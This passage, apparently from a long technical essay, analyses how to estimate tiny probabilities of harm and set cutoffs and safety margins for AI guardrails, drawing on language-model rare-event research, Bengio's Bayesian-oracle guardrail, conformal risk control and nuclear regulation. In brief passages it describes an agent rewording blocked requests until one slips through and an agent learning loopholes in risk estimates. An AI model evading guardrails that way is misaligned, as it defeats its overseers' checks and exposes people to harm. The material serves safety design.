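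Overstating the risk by the same factor increases the expected log loss by more: p(k − 1 − ln k), or 6.7p for k = 10. Log loss thus penalises a tenfold overstatement nearly five times as heavily as a tenfold understatement, whereas someone worried about catastrophes would want the understatement penalised more. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) uses a different score, the Itakura–Saito loss. It equals p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, so it depends only on the ratio of the true probability p to the estimate q.

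| Estimate | Excess log loss, as a multiple of p | Itakura–Saito loss |
|---|---|---|
| A hundredth of p | 3.6 | 94.4 |
| A tenth of p | 1.4 | 6.7 |
| Half of p | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Twice p | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Ten times p | 6.7 | 1.4 |
| A hundred times p | 94.4 | 3.6 |

The Itakura–Saito loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, which rare-event methods often produce. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a family of scores that stay finite. Like log loss, each is a weighted sum of regrets over all cutoffs t. The weight is 1/t^α, with a small adjustment that keeps the score finite at zero. Log loss behaves like α = 1 when probabilities are small, and the Itakura–Saito loss has α = 2. At α = 1.5, the score penalizes understating and overstating a probability by the same factor equally, and at higher α it penalizes understating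 more. All these scores are proper, so the predictor has no reason to exaggerate even when the penalty for understatement is heavy.

### How many cases it takes to notice

The excess log loss also measures how fast evidence against a wrong probability builds up. If the true risk is one in a million and the predicted risk is one in ten million, each case adds 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ nats of evidence on average. At that rate, it takes about 2.1 million cases to reach 3 nats, where the observed outcomes are 20 times as likely under the true probability as under the predicted one.

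Those 2.1 million cases would include about two catastrophes. A rarer event would require proportionally more cases, but the expected number of catastrophes would stay at about two, because only catastrophes count against the low estimate, while each safe case slightly supports it. An operator who relies on her own records will therefore discover a tenfold understatement of the risk mainly by suffering the harm. A record without catastrophes can rule out a high risk, but only after many cases. If the risk were one in a million, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no catastrophe in three million cases.

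Measuring a small probability accurately takes even more data. In n independent trials the expected number of events is np, and chance makes the count vary by about √(np). The relative error is therefore about 1/√(np), and for it to equal r,

**number of trials ≈ 1/(p r²).**

Measuring a 1% risk to within 10% of its value takes about 10,000 trials, and measuring a one-in-a-million risk with the same relative precision takes about 100 million. An additive error of 0.001 is much easier to achieve. For a one-in-a-million risk, a single trial that estimates the risk as 0 or 1 has a root-mean-square error of 0.001.

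### Estimating rare outputs without waiting for them

If the event is something a language model might write, researchers can look for it before deployment. Wu and Hilton tested ways to estimate how often a random input would make a chosen token the top prediction of a small model with one to four layers. They picked tokens with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, measured using about 4.3 billion runs for each type of input, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. Plain sampling nearly always returns zero in these conditions, so it can't distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰.

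*Importance sampling* draws from an altered distribution in which the event is more common, then weights each hit (a sample in which the event occurs) to correct for the alteration. Suppose the alteration makes every input that triggers a one-in-a-million event 10,000 times as likely. A thousand samples will contain about ten hits. Each counts as 1/10,000 of a hit, so the estimate is 10/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 10⁻⁶. Plain sampling would need about ten million samples to get ten hits. The estimate is correct on average, but if the altered distribution seldom produces some of the inputs that trigger the event, most estimates will be too low and a few will be far too high.

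Wu and Hilton also tried *activation extrapolation*, which doesn't need to find any input that triggers the rare output. One version splits each of the model's internal states into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and combines every first part with every second part. The states from 65,536 real runs then produce about 4.3 billion artificial states. Importance sampling was more accurate in their tests, but it fails when the triggering inputs are too hard to find. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from its input. Nobody could find an input that gives a chosen code, but the probability of that code is easy to calculate by treating the outputs as random.

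Before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody has in practice. The adjustment removed estimates of zero. Parulekar and Liu ran the same tests without it and found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while extrapolation tended to overestimate. Their own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more likely steps. For example, six steps with a 10% chance each give a probability of 10⁻⁶. When the score treated overestimates and underestimates alike, this method beat extrapolation on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. Extrapolation did better when the score penalized underestimates heavily, because it tended to overestimate. The best method therefore depends on what the operator would lose from each kind of error.

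Real failures usually involve whole answers instead of single tokens. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance that a model's randomly sampled answer to a given prompt would be harmful. They altered the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, then reweighted the results to correct for this. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities around 10⁻⁴. The plain-sampling estimates used 10,000 samples per prompt, which contain only one harmful answer on average at that probability, so the comparison is rough for the rarest cases. They also found that harmless rewording of a prompt could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one prompt may be far off for another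 with the same meaning.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tested much rarer events, with independently estimated probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹. They trained an altered copy of the model to produce the event more often, without using any examples of it. On GPT-2, a small model with about 120 million parameters, they used 128 samples per estimate. For events rarer than 10⁻⁷, 95% of repeated estimates were on average within a factor of 16 (1.2 orders of magnitude) of the true probability. For one family of events, which depended on particular tokens appearing in the text, the method was over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included. An operator with a cutoff of one in a million would still have to allow for a true risk of 16 in a million when an estimate falls at the cutoff.

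An estimate can also be calculated without sampling. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center, does this for simple neural networks with random weights, using much less computation than sampling. Trained networks don't have such a convenient structure, so the result may not carry over to them.

### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

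A company may test a model on 1,000 prompts and then deploy it to answer millions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict from the smaller set how likely the model was to behave badly on the worst prompt in the larger one. They measured the probability of bad behavior for each test prompt, even if the model had not behaved badly in the test. They then fitted a straight line to the ten highest probabilities on a transformed scale and extended it to larger numbers of prompts.

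One test of this method used 100 to 1,000 requests for dangerous chemical and biological information to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 such requests. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, compared with a factor of about 250 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the test prompts. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

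About 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. If this figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. An operator can't know beforehand whether her forecast is one of these. Jones and colleagues also drew the test and deployment prompts from the same source. Real users may change their prompts once they learn what works, which the forecast doesn't account for.

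### The chance that the argument is wrong

Sampling methods need an event that can be recognised in a model's output. They can't measure how often an experiment would destroy the Earth, so for such a risk people rely on a calculation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If A means that the argument is sound and X is the catastrophe, then

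**P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).**

Suppose a report calculates the risk of a catastrophe as one in a billion. The argument looks solid, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that it contains a serious flaw, in which case the risk is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then contributes 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶ to the total risk, a thousand times the reported figure. If the risk given a flaw were one in a hundred, the total would be about 10⁻⁵. Refining the calculated risk from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹² would barely change either total.

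One in a thousand may be too low an estimate of the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time. The flaw may also be in the scientific theory or the model of the situation. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out reactions involving one form of lithium.

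Their main example is the safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State. Physicists had calculated that its chance of producing a dangerous form of matter was below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%. The argument did turn out to have a gap, because it treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety even though nobody would have been around to observe anything else. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected this in 2005, after the machine had been running for five years, and put the risk below 10⁻¹² a year, which is lower than the original limit.

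The weakest part of the argument concerns the chance of disaster if the safety calculation is wrong, because a flawed proof that something is safe doesn't make it dangerous. For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues suppose that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion lives at risk and a one-in-10,000 chance that the safety argument is flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They think it would be too bold to assume this without further argument. But they don't show that the chance is higher, and someone who considered the disaster very unlikely before reading any safety report could reasonably disagree.

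They answer several other objections:

- **Extra uncertainty could lower the risk as well as raise it.** This is true for a middling probability, but when the calculated risk is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher.
- **No argument can ever remove the doubt.** Independent arguments can reduce it. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, both fail only one time in a million. The later safety case for the Geneva collider argues that any black holes would evaporate, and separately that, if they didn't, cosmic rays would already have made enough of them to destroy stars that astronomers can still see.
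- **The same reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil.** There is no plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, and not dropping it seems just as likely to do so.
- **Their own argument may be wrong.** Even with a 90% chance that it is, the one-in-a-billion estimate should rise to about one in ten million.

Some tiny probabilities are reliable, and lotteries depend on them. A lottery has a simple mechanism and a long record of results, so even if somebody miscalculated the odds of winning, the true odds would probably still be tiny. New technologies seldom have a simple mechanism or a long record of results.

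*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the argument to a physicist's estimate, given in a talk, that the chance of a black-hole disaster in Geneva was below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance that the estimate is wrong must be vastly larger than that. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers the opposite worry, "Pascal's mugging", that taking tiny probabilities seriously would let anyone forbid anything by claiming a big enough disaster. It replies that the claimed probabilities of disaster from AI are far from tiny. This may be right about AI, but it doesn't settle what to do when the probability really is tiny.

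The guardrail's operator faces a version of this problem. Suppose the predictor reports a one-in-a-billion risk, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that it badly misunderstands this kind of request, in which case the risk is one in a hundred. The overall risk is then about one in 100,000, ten times her cutoff. If she applied these numbers to every request, she would block everything. To avoid that, she needs an independent reason to think that most requests, such as one to translate a menu, would be harmless even if the predictor had misunderstood them.

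### How permitted risks add up

Suppose the guardrail allows a million actions, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. The chance that none of them causes a catastrophe is (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one is about 63%. The expected number of catastrophes is one, but some runs of a million actions contain two or more and others contain none.

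| Risk of each action | 100,000 actions | 1 million actions | 10 million actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 9.5% | 63% | 99.995% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If a predictor reported each small risk as a tenth of its true size, an operator accepting a combined 63% chance of catastrophe would believe the chance was 9.5%.

At the break-even cutoff, blocking all million actions would forgo about a million units of benefit, about the same as the loss from the one expected catastrophe, so a high total risk is not in itself a reason to block more actions. This assumes that losses simply add up and that the operator can carry on after each one. If a catastrophe would also end all the benefits of later actions, the loss assigned to it must include them, and 999,999 units may be far too low.

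She may instead want to limit the total chance directly. The chance of at least one catastrophe cannot exceed the sum of the individual risks, even if the risks are not independent. Limiting each of a million actions to a risk of 10⁻⁸ therefore keeps the total at or below 1%. This requires accurate estimates of even smaller probabilities, which is one reason to set safety margins as multiplicative factors.

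Risk can add up faster under limits on log-odds. If each answer doubles the odds of the same eventual harm, compared with withholding it, twenty answers would raise the risk from one in a million to 51%. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing the limit for the whole deployment among the separate releases, or keeping a running budget, but leave the details to future work. If 1,000 answers together may at most double the odds, and their effects compound in this way, each can raise the odds by only about 0.07%. Detecting a change that small in a one-in-a-million risk by plain sampling would take at least two trillion trials.

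When risks share a cause, a catastrophe is less likely than if the risks were independent, but many are more likely to occur together. Suppose a million requests arrive of a kind that the predictor described earlier has a one-in-a-thousand chance of misunderstanding. If it has misunderstood them, each carries a one-in-a-hundred risk of catastrophe, and otherwise one in a billion. The average risk is about 10⁻⁵ per request, so the expected number of catastrophes is about ten. If the risks were independent, at least one catastrophe would be almost certain. Because they share a cause, the chance of any catastrophe is only about 0.2%. Half of that chance comes from the case in which the predictor has misunderstood the requests, where about 10,000 catastrophes would be expected. An operator who survived the first and recognised its cause could prevent most of the rest by switching the system off.

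## Moving the cutoff to leave a safety margin

An operator who can't remove the errors from her predictor can compensate for them by blocking requests at a lower predicted probability. Suppose no prediction is wrong by more than m. If she lowers the cutoff from t to t − m, every request the guardrail allows has a predicted probability of at most t − m, so its reference probability is at most t. The distance m is the *safety margin*.

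With a break-even cutoff of 1% and a margin of 0.2 percentage points, the guardrail blocks every request whose predicted probability is above 0.8%. It then always blocks requests whose reference probability (again the ideal posterior) is above 1.0% and always allows those below 0.6%. Errors can still flip decisions on requests with reference probabilities between 0.6% and 1.0%. If requests are as dense in that range as around 1%, the same errors flip about as many decisions as before. However, these flips no longer let through requests with a risk above 1%.

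### The price of a margin

If the predictions are exact, the margin makes the guardrail block 10,000 more requests per million, those with a predicted probability of harm between 0.8% and 1.0%. About 90 of them would have caused harm, so blocking them avoids a loss of 8,910 units. Blocking the other 9,910, which were harmless, loses 9,910 units, for a net loss of 1,000. If requests near the cutoff have density ρ, a margin of width m adds an average loss of (a + b) × ρ × m² / 2 per request.

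The table gives the regret per million requests, compared with exact predictions and a 1% cutoff, when every prediction has the same error.

| Error in every prediction | Regret with a 1% cutoff | Regret with a 0.8% cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 points too low | 1,000 | 0 |
| 0.2 points too high | 1,000 | 4,000 |

If the predictor is equally likely to be too low or too high, the margin raises the average regret from 1,000 to 2,000 units. The margin adds the same 1,000 units whatever the size of the errors, as long as they average zero, are unrelated to the reference probability and stay within the range where the density is flat. An operator who cares only about her own expected costs therefore gains from this margin only if the predictor understates risks by more than half the margin, or 0.1 points, on average.

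A margin makes more sense if 1% is a limit on the risk anyone may be exposed to, or if other people bear part of the harm. In the earlier example, bystanders lose 900 units from each allowed harm, so preventing 90 harms saves them 81,000 units.

The guarantee also needs a limit on every error, but tests usually provide only an average. Suppose the root-mean-square distortion is 0.1 points and all of it falls on requests just above 1%. Without a margin, the guardrail could let through about 42,000 requests in a million that it should block. A margin of 0.2 points, twice the root-mean-square error, only reduces this to about 32,000, because each error has to be slightly larger to have the same effect.

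The error limit that Bengio and colleagues use for Scientist AI's margin may also fail on a small share of queries. If that share is 0.1%, the limit can fail on 1,000 requests in a million, and those could be the most dangerous ones. The risk is greater if an agent rewords blocked requests. If each rewording of a dangerous request had an independent 0.1% chance of an error large enough to let it through, an agent that tried 1,000 rewordings would succeed 63% of the time.

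### Margins for small probabilities

For a cutoff of one in a million, the safety margin has to divide the cutoff by some factor. If the predictor may understate a risk by up to a factor of ten, the guardrail should block everything with a predicted risk above one in ten million.

Such a margin can reduce the average regret even when errors are equally likely in either direction. If a catastrophe is a loss of 999,999 units, wrongly blocking a request loses at most 1 unit, but allowing one with a risk of ten in a million loses, on average, 9 units more than blocking it. Suppose requests are spread evenly over the orders of magnitude around the cutoff, and the predictor is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low. A tenfold margin then cuts the average regret by about 55%. The margin would help less, and might raise the regret, if far more requests had risks just below one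 in a million than just above it.

The margin for Scientist AI's guardrail has to cover the errors in both of its log-odds estimates. If the threshold is ln 2, or 0.69, and each estimate can be wrong by 0.1, the margin is 0.2 and the designers should lower the threshold to 0.49. If each can be wrong by 0.35, the margin is 0.7, which is larger than the threshold, so the guardrail can't safely release any answer.

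### The cutoff with the smallest worst-case regret

Rothblum and Yona move the cutoff for a different reason, which is to limit how much worse it can do than the best cutoff in hindsight. They assume that a decision-maker knows only her costs and the predictor's maximum calibration error, c (the largest gap between a prediction and the true frequency, which is the reference probability here). For each possible cutoff, they find the predictor and population that make this shortfall largest, then choose the cutoff whose largest shortfall is smallest.

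The worst case is a predictor that reports the same value for everybody. Suppose the cutoff is s. If the report is just low enough for the guardrail to allow everything, the true frequency could be as high as s + c, and allowing everything would lose (a + b) × (s + c − t) more than blocking it. If the report is just above s, the true frequency could be as low as s − c, and blocking everything would lose (a + b) × (t − s + c) more than allowing it. Lowering s reduces the first loss and raises the second by the same amount. The two are equal when s = t, so the break-even cutoff still minimizes the larger loss.

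This changes when c is larger than t, because a frequency can't fall below zero. Wrongly blocking everything then costs at most (a + b) × t, or 1 unit a request for the guardrail. If c is 1.5% and the cutoff stays at 1%, wrongly allowing everything could cost 1.5 units a request. Lowering the cutoff to 0.5% reduces that to 1 unit. The same thing happens in reverse near 100%, which gives the full formula:

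| Break-even cutoff t | Cutoff with the smallest worst-case regret |
|---|---|
| Up to c/2 | 0 (act on everybody) |
| c/2 to c | 2t − c |
| c to 1 − c | t |
| 1 − c to 1 − c/2 | 2t − (1 − c) |
| Above 1 − c/2 | 1 (act on nobody) |

When c lies between t and 2t, any cutoff below 2t − c has the same worst-case regret, because blocking everything also loses at most 1 unit per request. The formula gives the highest of these cutoffs, which is closest to break-even.

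Rothblum and Yona introduce the safety margin with a doctor whose cutoff for treatment is 5% and a patient whose predicted risk is 4%. They suggest treating this patient anyway, as a hedge against prediction error, because a missed illness is so much worse than a needless treatment. But under their formula, the doctor should do so only if the predictor can be wrong by more than six percentage points. The 5% cutoff already reflects how much worse a missed illness is, so smaller errors give no further reason to treat.

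A margin that guarantees safety moves the cutoff much sooner. For the guardrail, the two rules compare as follows:

| Maximum calibration error | Smallest worst-case regret | No group above 1% gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 1% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 points | 1% | 0.5% |
| 1 point | 1% | 0% (allow only predictions of zero) |
| 1.5 points | 0.5% | Block everything |
| 2 points | Block everything | Block everything |

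If predictions can be off by up to 0.5 percentage points, the regret-minimising guardrail could allow a group of requests predicted at 1% whose true frequency of harm is 1.5%. Its cutoff is not set lower because that could block an equally large group that should be allowed, which would be just as bad. An operator who has promised never to allow a 1.5% risk needs a safety margin instead. Like any guarantee based on calibration, the margin limits only the average risk within a group.

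Rothblum and Yona also give a formula for a limit on the *expected* calibration error, which is a weaker assurance because small groups can still have large errors. If the break-even cutoff is 1%, the adjusted cutoff again stays at 1% until the error limit reaches 1 percentage point, but it falls almost to zero by 1.01 points. An operator who can't measure her predictor's calibration error to within a hundredth of a point could therefore hardly tell whether to leave the cutoff alone or block nearly everything.

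### Predictions of death after a brain injury

Rothblum and Yona tested the adjustment on data from two trials of a drug for traumatic brain injury, in which 23% of the 2,159 patients died within six months. They fitted an ordinary statistical model to predict these deaths and compared the net benefit of the adjusted and break-even cutoffs.

The model trained on 80% of the patients was well calibrated, so there was little to correct. The version based on expected calibration error brought a small gain across 100 random splits of the data, but the version based on maximum error often did harm. Few patients had high predicted risks, so chance produced large calibration errors among them. The formula then moved the cutoff for low risks too, where the model was working well.

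They then trained the model on smaller samples, assuming calibration errors of 5, 10 or 20 points. With few patients, the adjustment prevented losses that the break-even cutoff would have caused. With more patients, assuming a 20-point error lost a good deal of net benefit, because the model's actual error was by then much smaller. These results are averages over cutoffs spread evenly from 0 to 100%, many of which would never suit a real treatment. The adjustment also leaves most cutoffs unchanged. With an assumed error of 5 points, it changes only those below 5% or above 95%.

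The adjustment helped most clearly with patients who had suffered a lack of oxygen. The model had no information on which patients these were, and its calibration was much worse for them. At some cutoffs, using the model for them was worse than having no model, and assuming a 20-point error practically eliminated this harm. With an error that large, a doctor following the formula would treat nearly everybody if their cutoff was below about 17%, and nobody if it was above about 83%. So the adjustment seems to have protected these patients largely because doctors would ignore the model at extreme cutoffs. To use the adjustment, a hospital would need to know in advance roughly how wrong the model would be, and it usually wouldn't know this for a subgroup that nobody has examined.

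### The most cautious plausible theory

A fixed margin is the same for every request, even though the evidence is much better for some requests than for others. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio and colleagues make the margin depend on how much the plausible theories of the world disagree about a particular action. The reference probability here is the chance of harm under the true theory.

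Suppose three theories fit the data so far, with posterior probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. Under them, a proposed action has a 0.1%, 2% and 20% chance of harm, respectively. The ordinary Bayesian estimate is the weighted average, 0.47%, so a guardrail with a 1% cutoff would allow the action. Bengio and colleagues propose two estimates that are more cautious.

The first multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the chance of harm it predicts, then uses the chance of harm from the theory with the highest product. Here the products are 0.09%, 0.18% and 0.2%, so the guardrail uses the third theory's 20% and blocks the action. If the observations are independent draws from one unchanging source, this estimate stays at or above the true risk once there is enough data. This is because the true theory becomes the most probable one, so another theory can have a higher product only if it predicts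 a higher chance of harm. The theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed.

The second estimate also works when observations depend on one another, as they do for an agent that learns while it acts. The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps a theory only if its probability is at least a fraction g of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The estimate is the highest chance of harm under any of the theories kept.

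| Method | Estimated chance of harm | Decision at a 1% cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0.47% | Allow |
| Highest product | 20% | Block |
| Plausible set, g = 0.5 | 0.1% | Allow |
| Plausible set, g = 0.05 | 2% | Block |
| Plausible set, g = 0.005 | 20% | Block |

With g = 0.5, the estimate is lower than the average because only the leading theory counts. The method is cautious only when g is small. If g is below δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in the set at every step and the guardrail never underestimates the risk. This is because in Bayesian learning, the chance that the true theory's probability ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ.

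The condition can be very strict. If the true theory started with a probability of one in a million and the operator wants 99% confidence, g has to be below one in 100 million. The guardrail then has to include theories that the evidence has all but ruled out. If the true theory has a prior probability of zero, there is no guarantee. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and a learner who considers only two theories, one biased towards heads and the other equally towards tails. The learner's belief swings between the two forever.

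### An exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten visible yes-or-no features, and its average payout is the number of those features that count towards the reward. The agent doesn't know which features count, so it starts with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally probable theories. Each payout varies randomly around the arm's average, and the machine explodes if one exceeds a set limit, roughly the average payout of the best arm in a typical game. The agent prefers high payouts, but these are also the ones that can make the machine explode. A game lasts at most 25 turns and ends early if the machine explodes or the guardrail rejects every arm.

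They ran 10,000 games for each guardrail at several cutoffs. For comparison, one guardrail "cheated" by using the true theory.

- **The cheating guardrail** had almost no explosions when the cutoff was low enough, but many when it was 10%. Taking a 10% risk on each of 25 turns leads to an explosion 93% of the time, so even perfect predictions don't make a high cutoff safe over a whole game.
- **The weighted average** had no explosions at low cutoffs. At higher ones it had many, and generally earned less than the cheating guardrail.
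- **The plausible set with g near 1** rejected few arms and had many explosions. The extra risk brought higher rewards up to a point, but at a 10% cutoff early explosions began to reduce them.
- **The plausible set with g near 0** rejected almost every arm, even at high cutoffs, so both explosions and rewards were low. The highest-product rule was similarly cautious.

For intermediate values of g, the plausible set performed much like the weighted average, though it sometimes led to more explosions and less reward. So in this experiment, the cautious methods mostly gave up reward for safety, as a lower cutoff would.

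In a separate test, the guardrail overestimated the risk far more often overall than the theorem requires when g was large. This overall rate is misleading, because the guardrail usually underestimated the risk for arms with a true 50% chance of an explosion. The overestimates came from the less dangerous arms, where they mattered less.

### Errors in the oracle itself

The simulation calculated every posterior exactly, which is possible with 1,024 theories but not with theories of the real world. It therefore tested caution about which theory is true, without the errors that a trained predictor adds. Bengio and colleagues list the effect of such errors as an open problem. They ask how to correct for them conservatively and how to ensure that the agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimates.

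If each theory's chance of harm is wrong by at most m, lowering the cutoff by m is enough. But the posterior probabilities may also be wrong, and the guardrail might then drop the true theory from the plausible set. If the predictor can understate a theory's probability by up to a factor of k, dividing g by k restores the guarantee, but it makes the set larger and the harm estimate more pessimistic. The guardrail also has to search the set for the theory that gives the highest chance of harm, and the estimate is too low if the search misses it.

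In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio considers it an advantage that more computing power brings the estimates closer to the true posteriors. He contrasts this with most scenarios of AI catastrophe, in which more powerful systems are more dangerous. More computing power wouldn't prevent excessive caution, though, because simple theories under which harmless actions count as harmful may remain plausible however much data the system has. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour might help to rule out these theories.

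When Bengio and colleagues presented the paper on the forum LessWrong, one co-author anticipated the main criticism, which is that many conservative rules would work with a reliable Bayesian oracle and the hard part is building one. The co-author agreed, and thought Bengio probably would too. Getting honest estimates of harm may require solving the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, which means getting a model to report what it has learned even where nobody can check the answer. The co-author described the aim as a safety case that includes proofs, which is more modest than a formal proof of safety. That seems the right way to read the results, because the theorems show what to do with good posteriors but not how to get them.

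### Choosing a cutoff from labelled cases

An operator with enough labelled examples can choose a cutoff without knowing how large the predictor's errors are. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI agents that operate a mobile phone. A model scores the risk of each proposed tap or swipe, and the system carries out the action if the score is below the cutoff. Otherwise, a second model decides whether to ask the user, have the agent reconsider or stop.

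The method, *conformal risk control*, starts from a budget B, the largest acceptable share of proposed actions that are harmful and still go ahead. The operator collects n past actions, labels each as harmful or harmless, and picks the highest cutoff for which

**(harmful actions that would go ahead + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ B.**

The extra 1 stands for the next action, which is assumed to be harmful and to go ahead. With 9,999 labelled actions and a budget B of 0.1%, at most nine harmful ones may go ahead, so the cutoff goes just below the tenth-lowest score among the harmful actions. If the next action is *exchangeable* with the labelled ones, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the expected share of all actions that are harmful and go ahead is at most B. This holds even if the scores are uncalibrated or aren't probabilities.

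A 1% budget is different from a 1% cutoff. In the earlier example with two groups of requests, only 0.59% of all requests are harmful. With enough labelled cases, a 1% budget would therefore let everything through, including the group with a 5% chance of harm. The formula counts harmful actions as a share of all *proposed* actions, although Feng and colleagues describe a 1% budget as ensuring that at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful. If the system carries out only a tenth of the proposed actions, up to a tenth of the actions it carries out could be harmful without exceeding the budget.

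The method also needs too much data for very small risks. A risk target of one in a million requires at least 999,999 labelled actions, and with exactly that many, the cutoff must not let any harmful action among them pass. Exchangeability is also a strong assumption on a phone, where apps change and each action in a task depends on the previous ones. Feng and colleagues partly correct for this by giving more weight to labelled actions from apps that are common in actual use, and by splitting the data into blocks of related actions. They report that their system met its risk target in tests that included 150 harmful and 150 harmless tasks. Neither correction protects against an attacker who looks for actions the model scores too low.

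### Risk limits for nuclear power plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long made decisions from small calculated probabilities that nobody can check against a record of accidents. Under its Regulatory Guide 1.174, first issued in 1998, an owner who wants to change the design or procedures covered by a nuclear plant's licence calculates how much the change would add to the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. The Commission normally won't consider an increase above one in 100,000. It may accept an increase between one in a million and one in 100,000 if the plant's total yearly chance of core damage is below about one in 10,000. It generally regards an increase below one in a million as very small.

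The guide treats these limits as approximate. Its diagram of acceptable changes uses gradual shading instead of sharp lines, and proposals get closer scrutiny as they approach a boundary. The owner also has to discuss the uncertainties in the calculation, keep adequate engineering margins and preserve several layers of protection, so a favourable number isn't enough for approval. An owner therefore gains little by adjusting a calculation from 1.01 to 0.99 in a million. However, this approach takes expert time and judgment for every case, so a guardrail that screens a million requests could use it only for the few that come close to the cutoff.

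## Deciding with ranges of probability

A safety margin replaces a predicted probability with a more cautious one. An operator could instead keep a range of probabilities. The guardrail that uses several plausible theories does this before it selects the worst. Suppose the operator's evidence about a request is consistent with any chance of harm from 0.6% to 1.4%. With a cutoff of 1%, she would allow the request if the chance were in the lower half of this range and block it if it were in the upper half.

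*Imprecise probability*, the theory of such ranges, represents a person's beliefs by a set of probability functions instead of one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each hold a precise opinion and update it by Bayes' rule. The philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley, who developed much of the theory, thought that when evidence is thin, a range can be the correct state of belief even after all the calculation is done. If they are right, some requests have no single reference probability p, so there is no fact about whether a decision on them is a flip. The guardrail examples below keep the simpler assumption that p is the ideal posterior and lies somewhere in the range.

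A range of probabilities can account for choices that no single probability can. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability for blue justifies both preferences, because the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the reverse. Someone who gives blue a range from 0 to 2/3 and judges each bet by its worst case will make both choices. Daniel Ellsberg published the problem in 1961. Some later experiments suggest that the pattern is rarer than people usually suppose.

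### Four decision rules

Over the range from 0.6% to 1.4%, the expected loss from allowing the request runs from 0.594 to 1.386 units, and the expected loss from blocking it runs from 0.994 down to 0.986. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares several rules for such cases, including these four:

- **Worst-case expected utility**, which Gilboa and Schmeidler derived from axioms in 1989, picks the action whose highest expected loss is smallest. It blocks the request, because 0.994 is less than 1.386.
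- **E-admissibility**, which Levi advocated, permits any action that is best for at least one probability in the range.
- **Maximality**, which Walley advocated, rules out an action only if one particular alternative is better at every probability in the range.
- **Interval dominance** rules out an action only if its lowest expected loss is above the highest expected loss of some alternative.

The last three rules permit both allowing and blocking. E-admissibility and maximality always agree when there are two options, and for this guardrail interval dominance agrees with them too. The three rules can differ when the guardrail has a third option, sending the request to a human reviewer. Using the earlier reviewer adds a loss of 0.4 units, and that reviewer misses some harmful requests, so the expected loss is 0.4 + 19p. Another reviewer never makes a mistake, but using that reviewer adds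 a loss of 0.992 units.

| Rule | Allow or block only | With the 0.4-unit reviewer | With the 0.992-unit reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case expected utility | Block | Review | Review |
| E-admissibility | Allow or block | Review | Allow or block |
| Maximality | Allow or block | Review | Any of the three |
| Interval dominance | Allow or block | Allow or review | Any of the three |

Using the 0.4-unit reviewer is better than allowing the request at every probability in the range. Interval dominance still permits allowing the request, because it compares the loss from allowing at 0.6% with the loss from reviewing at 1.4%, even though the request can't have both probabilities at once. Interval dominance is therefore the least useful of the four, but it is quick to compute.

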